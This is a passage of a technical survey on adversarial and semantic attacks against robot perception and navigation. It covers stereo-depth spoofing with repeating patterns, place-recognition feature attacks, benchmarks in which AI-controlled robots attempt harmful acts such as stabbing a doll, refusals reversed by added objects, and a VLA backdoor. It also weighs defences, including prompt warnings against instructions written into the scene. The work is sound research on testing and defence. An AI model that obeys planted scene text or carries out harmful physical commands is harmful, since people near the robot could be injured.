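where $z$ is the distance to the object, $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $b$ is the distance between the lenses and $d$ is the disparity in pixels. Suppose the lenses are 12 centimetres apart and the focal length is 1,000 pixels. A car with a disparity of 10 pixels is then 12 metres away.

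To measure the disparity, the software has to find the same point in both images. Vertical stripes make this difficult because one stripe looks much like the next. *DepthVanish* (2025), by Xing and colleagues, expresses the problem as

$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns).$$

Here $C$ measures how poorly point $x$ matches at disparity $d$, $s$ is the spacing of the pattern in pixels, and $n$ is any whole number. If the stripes on the car repeat every 5 pixels, disparities of 5, 10 and 15 fit about equally well. They correspond to distances of 24, 12 and 8 metres, so the car, which is 12 metres away, may seem to be 24 or 8 metres away.

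Driving closer doesn't necessarily correct the error. If the stripes repeat every $w$ metres on a flat surface facing the camera, the disparity and the spacing in pixels grow at the same rate as the robot approaches. A match that is off by $n$ repeats gives an estimated distance of

$$\hat{z} = z\,\frac{b}{b + nw}.$$

In the example, $w$ is 6 centimetres. A match one repeat too far along gives two-thirds of the true distance, whether the car is 12 metres away or 3. The robot could therefore get a series of wrong but consistent readings and have little basis for rejecting them.

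In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* reported evidence that this weakness is widespread. Sara Rampazzi's group, working with two universities in Japan, found it in several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and AI models. In a driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

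The announcement doesn't include the size of the distance errors or the number of trials, so it doesn't show how often a striped object would make a vehicle brake. Rampazzi stresses that the problem can occur without an attacker, because fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause it. A person could easily judge the distance to a fence, so deliberately placed stripes fit the definition of a semantic attack, even though they carry no message.

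The size a pattern needs to be is less clear. The University of Florida team found that a small, strategically placed one can be enough. But when Xing and colleagues repeated a pattern within a patch 7 metres away, the software still estimated its distance as 7.1 metres, perhaps because the edges of a small patch give the software something distinctive to match. Only after they optimised the pattern's structure did the patches fool two stereo networks, RAFT-Stereo and STTR, and a commercial Intel RealSense camera. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also searches over kinds of pattern, using reinforcement learning, and its patterns transferred to other models better than patches optimised pixel by pixel. Plain stripes may therefore need to cover a larger area than a designed pattern.

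Distance errors can affect drones in the same way. *Evaluation of the effect of optical illusion images on drone collision avoidance* (Kawaoka, Ebine and Mori, 2024) found that trick-art images misled stereo vision and could lead a simulated drone to hit an obstacle. *DoubleStar* (2021) showed the opposite error on a real DJI drone. Two projectors 7 metres from the drone in flight made it detect an obstacle half a metre away. This was not a semantic attack, because it used glare in the lenses, which has no meaning in the scene.

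Stereo vision needs both lenses to estimate distance, so the second doesn't protect against faults in the first. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), contaminating the cover of one camera was enough to corrupt the combined distance estimate.

### When the robot is wrong about where it is

Visual place recognition finds a robot's position by matching its current view with stored photographs taken at known places. A robot can use it to repeat a route driven earlier, or to correct its map when it returns to a familiar spot. The software converts each image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and estimates the robot's position as the place where the stored image with the closest vector to the current view's was taken.

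Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, tested five attacks on this process.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Pixel noise? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Sets some feature values to the same random number | No |
| Random | Sets some feature values to different random numbers | No |
| Query-based | Copies some feature values from an earlier view | No |
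| Reference-based | Copies some feature values from a stored image chosen at random | No |
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | Shifts the image's pixels slightly, using a network's gradients | Yes |

None of these attacks changes the scene, and the first four require access to the robot's software. They still help explain semantic attacks because they show what kind of false evidence makes a robot mistake one place for another.

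Adding random values did little damage because two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so the addition hardly changes which stored image is closest. Reference-based attacks did the most damage because the copied values are evidence for another real place. They worked especially well in an office, where many corridors look alike. A physical version might copy a distinctive noticeboard from one corridor to another, but Malone and colleagues did not test this.

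In the main experiment, the attacker altered about 40% of the images along a route, each time using one of the first four attacks to change between 10% and 50% of the feature values. The average position error for three place-recognition systems was 0.60 to 1.35 metres in the office and 0.65 to 1.44 metres on a university campus. When a simulated detector caught 95% of the attacks, the average error fell by more than half, which suggests that the attacks caused most of the error.

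The averages combine very small errors with very large ones. The median error was 0.10 to 0.20 metres, while the largest errors were about 35 metres in the office and 80 metres on the campus. If one match in 20 is wrong by 15 metres and the rest by 0.1 metres, the average error is about 0.85 metres, although the robot's estimated position is never off by that amount.

Malone and colleagues tested the pixel-noise attack separately, on 3,876 images from a drive through Oxford. They designed the noise using one system, MixVPR, then tried the same images on three others.

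| System | Average error, original images | Average error, with noise | Within 3 metres, original images | Within 3 metres, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixVPR | 2.86 m | 353.5 m | 86.2% | 24.5% |
| AP-GeM | 50.8 m | 118.0 m | 71.1% | 60.2% |
| NetVLAD | 103.6 m | 338.6 m | 68.0% | 45.6% |
| SALAD | 1.80 m | 2.43 m | 84.8% | 67.9% |

The errors are larger here partly because the route is kilometres long, so places that look alike can be farther apart. The share of images that SALAD matched to within 3 metres fell by 17 percentage points, but its average error rose by only 0.63 metres, so most of its new mistakes were probably only slightly over the 3-metre limit. The researchers designed the noise using each image's true position, which an attacker might not know.

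All these tests used recorded images, so no robot went off course. A single 35-metre jump in its estimated position might not misdirect a robot, because a robot that tracks its own movement can detect that it has not travelled that far between two images. An error that stays in the map is more serious. Malone and colleagues describe earlier work in which a highly textured patch, which an attacker could place in the real scene, caused the mapping system ORB-SLAM to wrongly detect a return to a place it had already visited. The system then distorted its map to join the two places, which would make later position estimates wrong as well.

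### Tracing a failure to the capability that caused it

When a robot stops in the wrong room, its final position doesn't show whether it misread a door, forgot where it had been or chose a bad route. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen et al.) presents CanTest, a tool that tries to identify the cause of such failures in VLN agents by checking their perception, memory, planning and decision capabilities separately.

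An instruction scores high if it caused a failure with a large underlying error. When the tool rewrites a high-scoring instruction, it usually makes a small change, such as naming another object in the same room. For a low-scoring instruction, it usually picks a different room. It also gives extra weight to capabilities that have caused few of the failures found so far.

After a failed episode, CanTest looks for the cause as follows:

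1. Compare the output of each capability at each step with a reference output, and list the errors.
2. Replace one wrong output with the reference output, and rerun the episode from that step.
3. If the robot now succeeds, count that error as a cause of the failure.
4. If several errors qualify, blame the earliest.

CanTest attributes a navigation failure to the earliest error whose correction would let the robot succeed. Suppose a robot mislabels a doorway at step 4 and forgets at step 9 that it has already searched the hall. If correcting either mistake would let it succeed, CanTest attributes the failure to perception, because the robot mislabelled the doorway first.

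The table shows results for three agents in simulated buildings. The shares are calculated from the number of failures attributed to each capability, with random instructions and with CanTest's search. The last column shows how often replacing the faulty output repaired a failure.

| Capability | What the tool checks | Share of failures, random | Share of failures, CanTest | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
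| Perception | Object labels and positions in the image | 25–30% | 26–31% | 84–86% |
| Memory | The agent's account of what it has seen | 16–20% | 18–26% | 81–84% |
| Planning | The planned route against a near-shortest one | 24% | 20–28% | 86–90% |
| Decision | The chosen action against the previous plan | 26–31% | 24–27% | 95–97% |

The random tests are a better guide to how often each capability fails, because CanTest's weighting makes the shares more equal. Even in the random tests, perception accounts for less than a third of the failures, so a robot with perfect vision would still get lost quite often, at least on ordinary instructions like these. Chen and colleagues did not test attacks, and an attack on the scene would presumably raise perception's share.

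When 100 of the failures CanTest found in one agent were sorted by hand, they fell into eight types. These included looping, where the robot keeps going in circles, and remembering events in the wrong order. Neither type appeared in a sample of 100 failures found by the best competing tool.

Chen and colleagues suggest that perception, memory and planning errors are harder to repair because their effects spread to later decisions. But the repair rates are puzzling, because CanTest attributes a failure to an error only if correcting that error turns the failure into a success, so almost every attributed failure should be repairable. The 3% to 19% that were not repaired may mean that the agents behave differently from run to run, or that the repair test used a different procedure.

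Correcting one error at a time would also work poorly for diagnosing semantic attacks. If a misleading sign is visible for six steps, correcting the robot's reading at step 4 may not help, because the robot can misread the sign again at step 5. CanTest could then find no single cause, even though the sign caused the whole failure. A test for attacks would need to correct every reading of the same object at once.

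The method also needs a separate output from each capability, which a VLA policy may not have.

### How errors add up and when robots recover

Long routes give a robot more chances to go wrong. If each of 20 steps has an independent 5% chance of a wrong action, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. It would be a mistake to conclude that the robot fails 64% of the time, because a robot that turns into the wrong room can often turn round and leave. If a robot has a chance $p$ of an error at each of $n$ steps and recovers from a fraction $r$ of its errors, all independently, the chance of failure is

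$$1 - \bigl(1 - p(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

A robot that recovers from half of its errors fails 40% of the time. The two VLN systems in *BeliefNav* recovered quickly in only 8% and 27% of cases. If those were the only recoveries, they would fail 61% and 53% of the time. These failure rates are probably somewhat high, since a robot may also recover later or reach its goal by another route.

An attack can make the 64% too low instead. The 5% error rate describes ordinary scenes, and a misleading object raises it for as long as the robot can see it. Suppose a false sign is visible for 5 of the 20 steps and raises the chance of a wrong action to 40% at each of them. The chance of at least one wrong action is then

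$$1 - 0.95^{15} \times 0.6^{5} \approx 96\%.$$

The sign also makes recovery less likely, because the robot may misread it again when it tries to correct its course. If each action has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that one wrong action is immediately followed by two more is 0.25%. If the sign stays in view and each misreading makes the next one 90% likely, the chance is 81%. This helps explain why Lee and colleagues' textured objects did far more harm when they drew the robot's gripper towards them, which kept the objects in view.

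If the overall error rate stays at 5% but the errors cluster, fewer than 64% of episodes will contain one, though errors in those episodes will be harder to recover from.

Recovery also depends on how often the robot looks again. Many VLA policies commit to several movements at once, so small errors add up until the next look. An error of 2 centimetres per movement becomes 20 centimetres after ten movements. *SilentDrift* describes a hidden backdoor in such policies that exploits this buildup.

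Malone and colleagues tried to include accumulated error in their study of place recognition by assuming that a robot is permanently lost once the attacker has altered more than half of the images on its route. Under this assumption, robots without a detector completed roughly 75% to 95% of their routes. When the researchers lowered the threshold to a third of the images, completion fell to between 10% and 20% in one set of tests. These rates depend mainly on the choice of threshold, because the attacker altered about 40% of the images on average, which is between the two thresholds.

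A robot can recover from a detour, but not from a collision or a landing on an unsafe roof. In most VLN benchmarks, the stop action ends the episode, so a single wrong decision to stop is final. This may be why, on the R2R benchmark, Yang and colleagues' repainted objects made robots stop much more often than they led them to a chosen destination, which required several wrong steps in a row. A real robot that stops too early could continue if someone told it that it had not arrived.

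## Measuring robustness to semantic attacks

Robots fail on some ordinary routes and recover from some attacks, so a single failure in front of a misleading sign proves little. A robustness test has to show how much more often the robot fails with the sign than without it, and whether the difference holds for other signs, routes and robots.

### How often current models fail with no attacker

*IndustryNav* (Li, Li et al., 2025) measures how well general-purpose VLMs navigate without an attacker, and now includes models released in 2026. The benchmark has 24 simulated warehouses, each with four routes and moving forklifts, ground robots and workers. At every step, the model receives one camera image, its own coordinates and the goal's, and a record of its last five steps. It then moves forward about 1.5 metres, turns 45 degrees or stops. A run succeeds if the robot ends within 2 metres of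 the goal.

The table gives results for five of the eleven VLMs and two other methods. The last column is the average share of forward moves in which the robot covered less than 95% of the intended distance, which the researchers treat as a sign of a collision.

| System | Success rate | Forward moves cut short |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.38% | 4.85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.04% | 4.76% |
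| GLM-5.3-Flash | 41.67% | 10.54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.83% | 3.79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.79% | 46.55% |
| Policy trained on the task (PPO) | 73.56% | 11.87% |
| Route planner with a full map (A*) | 100% | 5.55% |

The best VLM failed four in ten runs and GPT-6 Astra failed about half, although both were given the goal's coordinates. GPT-6 Astra did much better on R2R route instructions, completing 79 to 84 out of 100. Because a model's failure rate without an attack varies with the task, a tester has to measure it on the same routes used for the attack.

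GPT-5.6 Sol had the fewest blocked moves but reached only a fifth of its goals. Conversely, an attack could make a robot hit a forklift but still reach its goal, and the success rate would not show the collision.

The estimates are rough because each model had at most 96 runs. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's success rate is about 41% to 61%. A tester would need nearly 400 independent runs with an attack, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the attack raised the model's failure rate from 49% to 59%.

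Robots also fail more often in buildings they weren't trained in. On 24 routes in six warehouses, the PPO policy succeeded 66.67% of the time when it had trained on other routes in those warehouses and 41.67% when it had not trained there at all. A tester who compared attacked runs in a new warehouse with clean runs in a familiar one would mistake this 25-percentage-point difference for an effect of the attack.

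Similar errors occur in household tasks. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found that current Claude models often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures and say that the rates do not reflect the real world.

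### Several attack success rates from one experiment

A high clean failure rate makes ASR hard to interpret. Suppose a robot completes 60 of 100 routes in ordinary scenes and 45 after an attacker changes the scenes. Under attack, it fails on 20 of the 60 routes it had completed and completes 5 of the 40 it had failed. It ends where the attacker wanted in 8 of the attacked runs. These results give four different rates.

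| What counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure under attack | 55 of 100 | 55% |
| A failure on a route completed without the attack | 20 of 60 | 33% |
| The fall in the success rate | 60 − 45, of 100 | 15% |
| Arrival at the attacker's destination | 8 of 100 | 8% |

Published studies use all four. DURA's rate for robot arms counts every failure, while AdvNav's counts only failures on instructions that the robot completed with clean images. Chen, Tu and colleagues compared success rates with and without their patch, and Yang and colleagues measured how often the robot ended at the attacker's destination. CHAI's main results count single answers about images, and RedVLA's rate allows up to ten placements of an object.

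DURA's 100% against OpenVLA doesn't show that it is a stronger attack than AdvNav, which reached 49.70% against HAMT. In DURA's test, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its tasks with no patch in view, the attacker had access to the model's gradients, and the task was to move objects on a table. Changing any of these conditions could affect the rate more than switching attack methods would.

The robot completed five routes only when it was under attack. A misleading sign rarely helps a robot, so these successes suggest that its results vary by chance, and chance will have caused some of the 20 new failures as well.

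GPT-6 Astra's 51% success rate in *IndustryNav* shows how large this problem could be. If each run independently had a 51% chance of success, a change that did nothing would still have an ASR of 49% under AdvNav's definition. If the robot behaved identically on every run, the same change would have an ASR of zero. Only repeated clean runs on the same routes can show where a robot falls between these extremes.

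"Failure" can mean either attempting a harmful act or completing it. Robocurve, an independent evaluator of robots, asked models controlling a two-armed robot to carry out harmful acts, such as stabbing a baby doll. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra attempted the act in 97% of trials and succeeded in 62% of those attempts. MolmoAct2, a VLA policy, refused nothing but completed only 6% of the harmful trials, so counting only completed acts would make it look safe when it was merely clumsy.

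Measured robustness also depends on the test setting. In *SayDo* (2026), the average rate of unsafe actions across six VLMs rose from 14% in chat to 47% in closed-loop simulation. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, so the average describes neither group well.

### What a report of an attack should contain

To interpret an attack success rate, a reader needs most of the following.

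| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Failures without the attack, on the same routes and with as many reruns | Separates the attack's effect from ordinary failures |
| The attacker's goal, and what counts as reaching it | Identifies which of the possible rates the paper gives |
| Access to the model, and all queries, including offline ones | Shows who could carry out the attack |
| The allowed range of each change, and whether people still knew what to do | Excludes scenes in which anyone would fail |
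| The number of scenes, and the number of runs per scene | Gives the margin of error |
| Results for an unoptimised change of the same kind and size | Shows whether the search achieved anything |
| Results on unseen scenes, other models and real hardware | Shows whether the attack transfers |

Repeated attempts can account for much of a high attack success rate (ASR), as they probably did for RedVLA. Reporting ASR after one, ten and a hundred attempts would make it easier to compare attacks with different query budgets.

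A search for attacks also finds failures that happen by chance. Suppose a robot fails one run in ten whatever the scene, and a search tries 200 harmless scenes once each. About 20 of them will look like successful attacks. If the tester reruns each of those 20 scenes ten times and counts only scenes that cause five or more failures, almost all the false alarms disappear, because a harmless scene has only about a 0.2% chance of failing that often.

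Matched controls test the attacker's explanation of why an attack works. *Refusals That Bend* (2026) studies VLM planners that refuse unsafe tasks, and finds that adding one object to the scene could reverse 20.2% of the refusals. A randomly drawn object worked as often as one chosen for the task, which suggests that an attacker does not have to find a particular object. EnvTrap used harmless but odd scenes as the same kind of control, and its results supported the researchers' explanation.

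Physical tests tend to be small, so they need confidence intervals. *PASA-KV* (2026), which attacks a robot arm by laying a digital patch over its camera image, reports ten trials per condition with 95% intervals. Under the stronger version of the attack, the arm completed 0 of 10 attempts at each of three tasks, but each interval extends to a success rate of 28%. On a fourth task, the arm failed all ten attempts without the patch, so the researchers made no comparison. A study that counted every failure as a successful attack could have reported an ASR of 100% for that task.

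In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), GPT-6 Astra produced the harmful outcome in all five physical tasks, each run once. The researchers treat this as evidence that the risk is real and decline to estimate a failure rate. If all the tasks had the same failure rate, five out of five would be consistent with a rate as low as 55%.

### What RoboSpoof altered and measured

A control also changes the interpretation of RoboSpoof, Robocurve's November 2026 tests of five current models on a real two-armed robot. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026), published on a Russian security news site, describes five instructions that the models should have refused, including stabbing an object that was in fact a baby doll, pouring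 water into a toaster and mixing bleach with ammonia.

The researchers altered only the images from the robot's three cameras, not the objects on the table. In one condition they blurred every frame. In another they replaced the doll and a power socket with apples and the toaster with a pot, and gave the bottles of chemicals the labels of ordinary drinks.

| Images | Harmful attempts, all models | Gemini 4 Argon | Each of the other four models |
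|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81 of 300 (27%) | not reported | not reported |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 (88%) | 45% | 97–100% |
| Objects replaced | 291 of 300 (97%) | 85% | almost all |

Replacing the objects raised the rate of harmful attempts by 70 percentage points over unaltered images, but by only 9 points over blurred ones. Hiding the evidence of danger was therefore enough to produce most of the effect, even without a convincing fake.

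Both conditions altered the image stream, not the scene, so neither is a semantic attack in the sense used here. A person who saw only the altered video would also have believed that the knife was going into an apple, so obeying the instruction doesn't show poor judgement. The blurred images are a better test of judgement, because a careful person who couldn't see what they were about to stab would ask first.

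The percentages measure attempts, which a separate AI model identified. They are not injury rates, because the containers were empty, the socket had no power, and nobody checked where the objects ended up.

The baseline of 27% also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) ran Robocurve's earlier RoboHarm tests with unaltered images. Six models refused only 18% of 612 trials when they controlled the position of a physical robot's grippers. Three of the six were also tested in RoboSpoof. But the RoboHarm tasks included putting a can of compressed air on a burner and a power bank in water, and the models refused those two in only 8 of 254 trials. RoboSpoof's dangers were probably easier to recognise.

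### NavTrust and the average case

Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *NavTrust*, did for moving robots what RoboSpoof's blur did for arms, but with many more kinds of fault. The benchmark, from March 2026, runs routes in simulated buildings with and without a corruption of what the robot receives:

- **Camera images:** motion blur, dim uneven light with or without sensor noise, spatter on the lens, lens flare, poor focus, a black disc in the middle of the picture, and randomly lost frames.
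- **Depth readings:** random noise, missing readings like those that glass causes, false echoes near corners and shiny surfaces, and coarse rounding.
- **Instructions:** rewrites in four styles, capital letters on important words, masked words, misleading phrases in front of the instruction, and misleading phrases in the model's system prompt.

The researchers tested seven systems. ETPNav, NaVid and Uni-NaVid follow route instructions, while WMNav, L3MVN, PSL and VLFM search for objects. Image and depth corruptions had a fixed severity of 0.5 or 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The summary measure is the performance retention score,

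$$\mathrm{PRS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{m_k}{m_0},$$

where $m_0$ is the success rate without corruption and $m_k$ is the success rate under corruption $k$. A robot that keeps its full performance scores 1.

With corrupted images, VLFM scored 0.94, compared with 0.64 for Uni-NaVid and 0.62 for NaVid on the RxR benchmark. WMNav, which looks all around before it moves, also kept most of its performance. When frames were lost, success rates fell by 22 to 27 percentage points for NaVid, Uni-NaVid and PSL, which have no depth sensor. ETPNav, which has one, lost 15 points, and L3MVN lost none. Some systems did worse in dim light with sensor noise, where NaVid lost 29 points on R2R and PSL lost 31.

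Depth corruptions reversed part of this ranking. The table gives success rates for the four systems that use depth, with ETPNav's measured on RxR. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the reported averages.

| System | No corruption | Random noise | Missing readings | False echoes | Coarse rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETPNav | 56% | 53% | 37% | 53% | about 52% |
| WMNav | 55% | 49% | about 44% | 47% | 51% |
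| L3MVN | 50% | 2% | 25% | 34% | 51% |
| VLFM | 50% | 0% | above 25% | 27% | 49% |

VLFM was the most robust system when the camera images were bad, but it never reached its goal when the depth readings were noisy. Jiang and colleagues explain that corrupted depth distorts the map a robot plans with. WMNav was probably less affected because its VLM reasons about the colour images and uses depth only to work out where things are.

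ETPNav was the least robust to changes in the instructions, with an average score of 0.48 on RxR, compared with 0.58 for Uni-NaVid and 0.64 for NaVid. Capital letters made almost no difference. Rewriting the instruction in a professional or formal style lowered success by 22 to 26 points for NaVid, 31 to 36 for Uni-NaVid and 37 to 40 for ETPNav. Removing half of the less important words lowered it less, by 12, 21 and 28 points respectively. A language model rewrote the instructions, so some of the loss may come from details that it changed or left out.

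The researchers also tested ETPNav and Uni-NaVid on a real wheeled robot in a laboratory. Under normal conditions, each reached the goal in 25 steps. With dim, noisy images or lost frames, Uni-NaVid failed and ETPNav needed 50 or 52 steps. With masked words, ETPNav failed and Uni-NaVid needed 41 steps. These results agree with the simulations, but one step count per condition is not enough to calculate a failure rate.

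Averaging results across corruptions suits ordinary faults but not attacks, because an attacker may be able to choose the most damaging corruption. L3MVN scores 0.56 across four depth corruptions, meaning it keeps just over half its performance on average. Under random noise, the worst of the four, it keeps 4%.

Even 4% might not be the worst case, because *NavTrust* also randomizes the details of each corruption. It drops each frame with a fixed probability and places lens flare at random. Suppose a robot needs at least one of two particular frames to notice a doorway, and each frame has a 25% chance of being dropped. The robot will lose both only about 6% of the time, whereas an attacker who could choose the same number of frames would remove both every time. Jiang and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to the robot, which they leave to future work. Most of their image corruptions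 also arise in the camera and don't correspond to anything in the scene. Dim light is the closest to a semantic change.

### Using a network's explanations to guide a test

Sohail and colleagues went beyond average faults in October 2026 by searching for damaging ones. They tested a neural network that steers a small rover around a taped track. Their method uses an explanation of the network's decisions to decide where to alter its camera image:

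1. Group 16,048 camera images by their content and the robot's movement, and keep one image from each of 51 groups.
2. Estimate how much each pixel contributes to the steering command, using a technique called integrated gradients, and add up the results over the 51 images.
3. Evolve a pattern of up to ten small discs of noise, favouring the most influential parts of the image. The aim is to change the steering as much as possible while altering as few pixels as possible.

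The discs cover less than a tenth of the image and have no meaning in the scene, so this is not a semantic attack. The study is useful here because it tests the whole system, counting a pattern that changes the steering as a success only if the rover leaves the track.

In simulation, a median of 70.0% of the patterns from each search with the full method made the rover leave the track, compared with 57.5% for a search over many images without the explanation and 50.0% for a search on single images. About three in ten patterns from the full method therefore changed the network's output without causing a failure.

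The researchers then tried 60 patterns once each on the physical rover, including 30 that had made the simulated rover fail and 30 that had not. After every recharge or reconnection, the rover had to complete two clean laps before testing continued, which reduced the risk of blaming the noise for failures caused by a weak battery.

The simulator's precision was 0.95, but it missed many real failures. At that precision, about 28 of its 30 predicted failures were real. If these were 67% of all the real failures, there were about 42 in total, so roughly 14 of the 30 patterns that looked harmless in simulation made the real rover fail. These counts are approximate because no whole number out of 30 gives exactly 0.95, and with one run per pattern, some of the 14 may be chance failures. Even so, the odds that the real rover would stay on the track after a pattern passed in simulation were only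 slightly better than even.

The 67% figure depends on how the researchers chose the sample. If 70% of all 600 patterns failed in simulation and the same error rates applied, the simulator would have predicted about 83% of the real failures. A study that reports such a percentage should also state what share of its test cases failed in simulation.

Simulated and physical averages can also agree by accident. In the RoboHarm tests by Sun and colleagues, models that controlled the position of the grippers refused 19% of simulated trials and 18% of physical ones. When models controlled the joint angles directly, the rates were 31% and 41%. Part of that gap came from GPT-6 Astra, which refused half of its physical toaster trials because it could not verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool, a reason no robot agent gave in simulation.

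### What 300 safe runs prove

Testers often run a robot in random scenes and count the failures. If it fails in none of $n$ independent scenes, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate $p$ comes from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 scenes, the bound is 0.99%. The robot may therefore still fail in nearly one scene in a hundred.

Now suppose that 0.1% of scenes cause a failure. The chance that 300 random scenes include at least one of them is

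$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 26\%.$$

About three in four such tests would find nothing. A 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs in one scene out of a thousand requires testing 2,995 scenes. At the 15 minutes per run that *SADA* needed for driving, that takes about a month of continuous simulation. A failure this rare may be tolerable in everyday use, but its rarity gives little protection against an attacker who finds the scene and can recreate it whenever the robot comes past.

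The bound applies only to scenes like those tested. A robot that passes 300 tests in tidy offices may fail far more often in a warehouse. The bound also assumes that the scenes are independent. If a tester runs 30 routes in each of ten buildings, and failure depends on a feature shared across a building, such as glass walls, the effective sample is ten buildings, and observing no failures gives an upper bound of 26%.

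A single reproducible failure found by a guided search proves that the robot has a weakness. But if the search finds no failures, the $3/n$ rule doesn't apply, because the scenes were not drawn at random. A thorough test therefore needs a random sample as well as a search.

### What formal guarantees can and cannot cover

A formal guarantee covers every scene in a defined set, including those nobody has tested. In the notation of *SADA*, it is a proof that

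$$Q(A, E_\mu) > \epsilon \quad \text{for every } \mu \in M,$$

where $M$ is the set of allowed scene parameters.

Such a proof can combine tests with a limit on how fast the result can change. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and changing it by some amount changes the robot's closest distance to a person by at most 0.5 metres times that amount. A tester tries 11 evenly spaced settings from 0 to 1. Every other setting is within 0.05 of one of these, so the distance there can be at most 0.025 metres smaller. If the robot stayed at least 0.53 metres away in all 11 tests, it will stay at least half a metre away at every brightness in the range.

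That limit is hard to prove. A robot choosing between two doorways may switch from one to the other after a tiny change in the light, and its distance from a person can then jump. The number of tests also grows from 11 for one parameter to 214 million for eight.

Another approach uses the network's weights to calculate all the outputs it could produce for a range of inputs. This is simplest for pixel noise, where the range of each pixel is known. For changes in a lamp's brightness, the calculation also needs a formula for how every pixel changes with the brightness. A proof that the network is robust to pixel noise does not show that it is robust to dimming the lamp, because even modest dimming changes many pixels by more than the noise limit used in the proof.

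A robustness proof usually covers one image at a time. In a closed loop, a range of possible actions leads to a range of possible positions, each with a different camera view. Unless the robot's control system brings these positions back together, the range widens at every step until the proof can rule out very little.

Guarantees are easier to prove for a hand-written planner that uses only a few measurements. Under the Apollo rule described earlier, the car needs 2.11 metres of free width and adds a margin of 0.4 metres to every obstacle. Boxes outside the lane can remove at most 0.8 metres of its width, so no arrangement of them can make the car treat a lane at least 2.91 metres wide as blocked. This proof assumes that the car locates the boxes correctly. In a lane of exactly 2.91 metres, an error of a few centimetres could stop the car.

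No proof covers changes that $M$ leaves out. A tester can check every sign in a fixed list, but not every sentence that someone might write, and a proof about brightness does not apply to striped patterns or a moved cabinet. If $E_\mu$ is a simulator, the guarantee applies to a real building only as far as the simulator matches that building. Outside testers also cannot do calculations that use a network's weights when the robot relies on a model whose developer keeps the weights private, as with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini.

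## Defences and what they have been shown to do

No proof covers every sign or layout a robot might encounter, so engineers also need defences whose effectiveness they can test but not prove. A defence can clean the camera image, change the robot's training, flag suspicious position estimates or check an action before the robot takes it. Most reduce the robot's normal performance. In their 2025 safety survey, Wang and colleagues described research on physical defences for navigation as limited and noted that researchers had often designed existing defences for other tasks.

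### Cleaning the camera image

*FlowDec* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) places an image-cleaning network between the camera and NaVid, one of the VLN models in *NavTrust*. NaVid needs no retraining. The network starts from a mixture of 95% random noise and 5% damaged frame, both in compressed form, and shifts it towards a clean image. The researchers trained the network on artificially distorted pictures, not on the corruptions they later used in the test.

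Cleaning each frame separately can make a wall look different from one frame to the next, which confuses a model that relies on a series of images. FlowDec therefore compares each change with the robot's last action. From 2.4 million pairs of frames, Zhang and Chen calculated how the compressed image normally changes after a step forward or a turn. Let $w$ be the distance between the actual change and the normal one. If $w$ exceeds 0.25, the network cleans the frame again, this time using the previous frame as well, and gets a new distance $\tilde{w}$. If $\tilde{w}$ is smaller than $w$, the output combines the two versions, $z_1$ and $z_2$:

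$$z = \frac{\tilde{w}}{w+\tilde{w}}\,z_1 + \frac{w}{w+\tilde{w}}\,z_2.$$

With $w = 0.4$ and $\tilde{w} = 0.2$, the second version gets two-thirds of the weight.

The main test used the six most damaging of twelve corruptions, including fog, snow and sensor noise. Zhang and Chen report relative gains in success rate of 25.33% on R2R and 9.37% on RxR. The table gives the corresponding average success rates.

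| Benchmark | Clean images | Corrupted images | Corrupted images with FlowDec | Clean images with FlowDec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | 41.4% | 21.6% | about 27.0% | 40.9% |
| RxR | 45.7% | 30.7% | about 33.6% | 45.4% |

FlowDec recovered roughly 28% of the success lost to image corruption on R2R and 19% on RxR. It barely reduced success on clean images and added 0.17 seconds to the 0.37 seconds that NaVid needs per step. Another image-cleaning method, SCUNet, lowered success on the corrupted RxR images from 30.7% to 22.9%.

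On a real four-legged robot, NaVid completed 25 of 80 runs with FlowDec and 14 of 80 without it. In the two outdoor tasks, where the light changed and movement blurred the picture, it completed 14 of 40 runs with FlowDec and 9 of 40 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

None of these tests involved an attacker. A misleading sign or a moved cabinet is an ordinary part of the scene, so even a perfect cleaning network would reproduce it. FlowDec could help only with changes that degrade the view, such as fog or dim light, and the six corruptions tested did not include dim light.

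### Masking or distrusting written words

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences against the notes they had used to mislead robot-arm planners. The first adds a warning to the prompt that the model should ignore instructions written in the scene. The second gives the same model the image, the operator's command and the finished plan in a separate call, and has it judge whether the plan follows the command. The third uses text-detection software to find writing in the image and paint over it. The table gives attack success rates.

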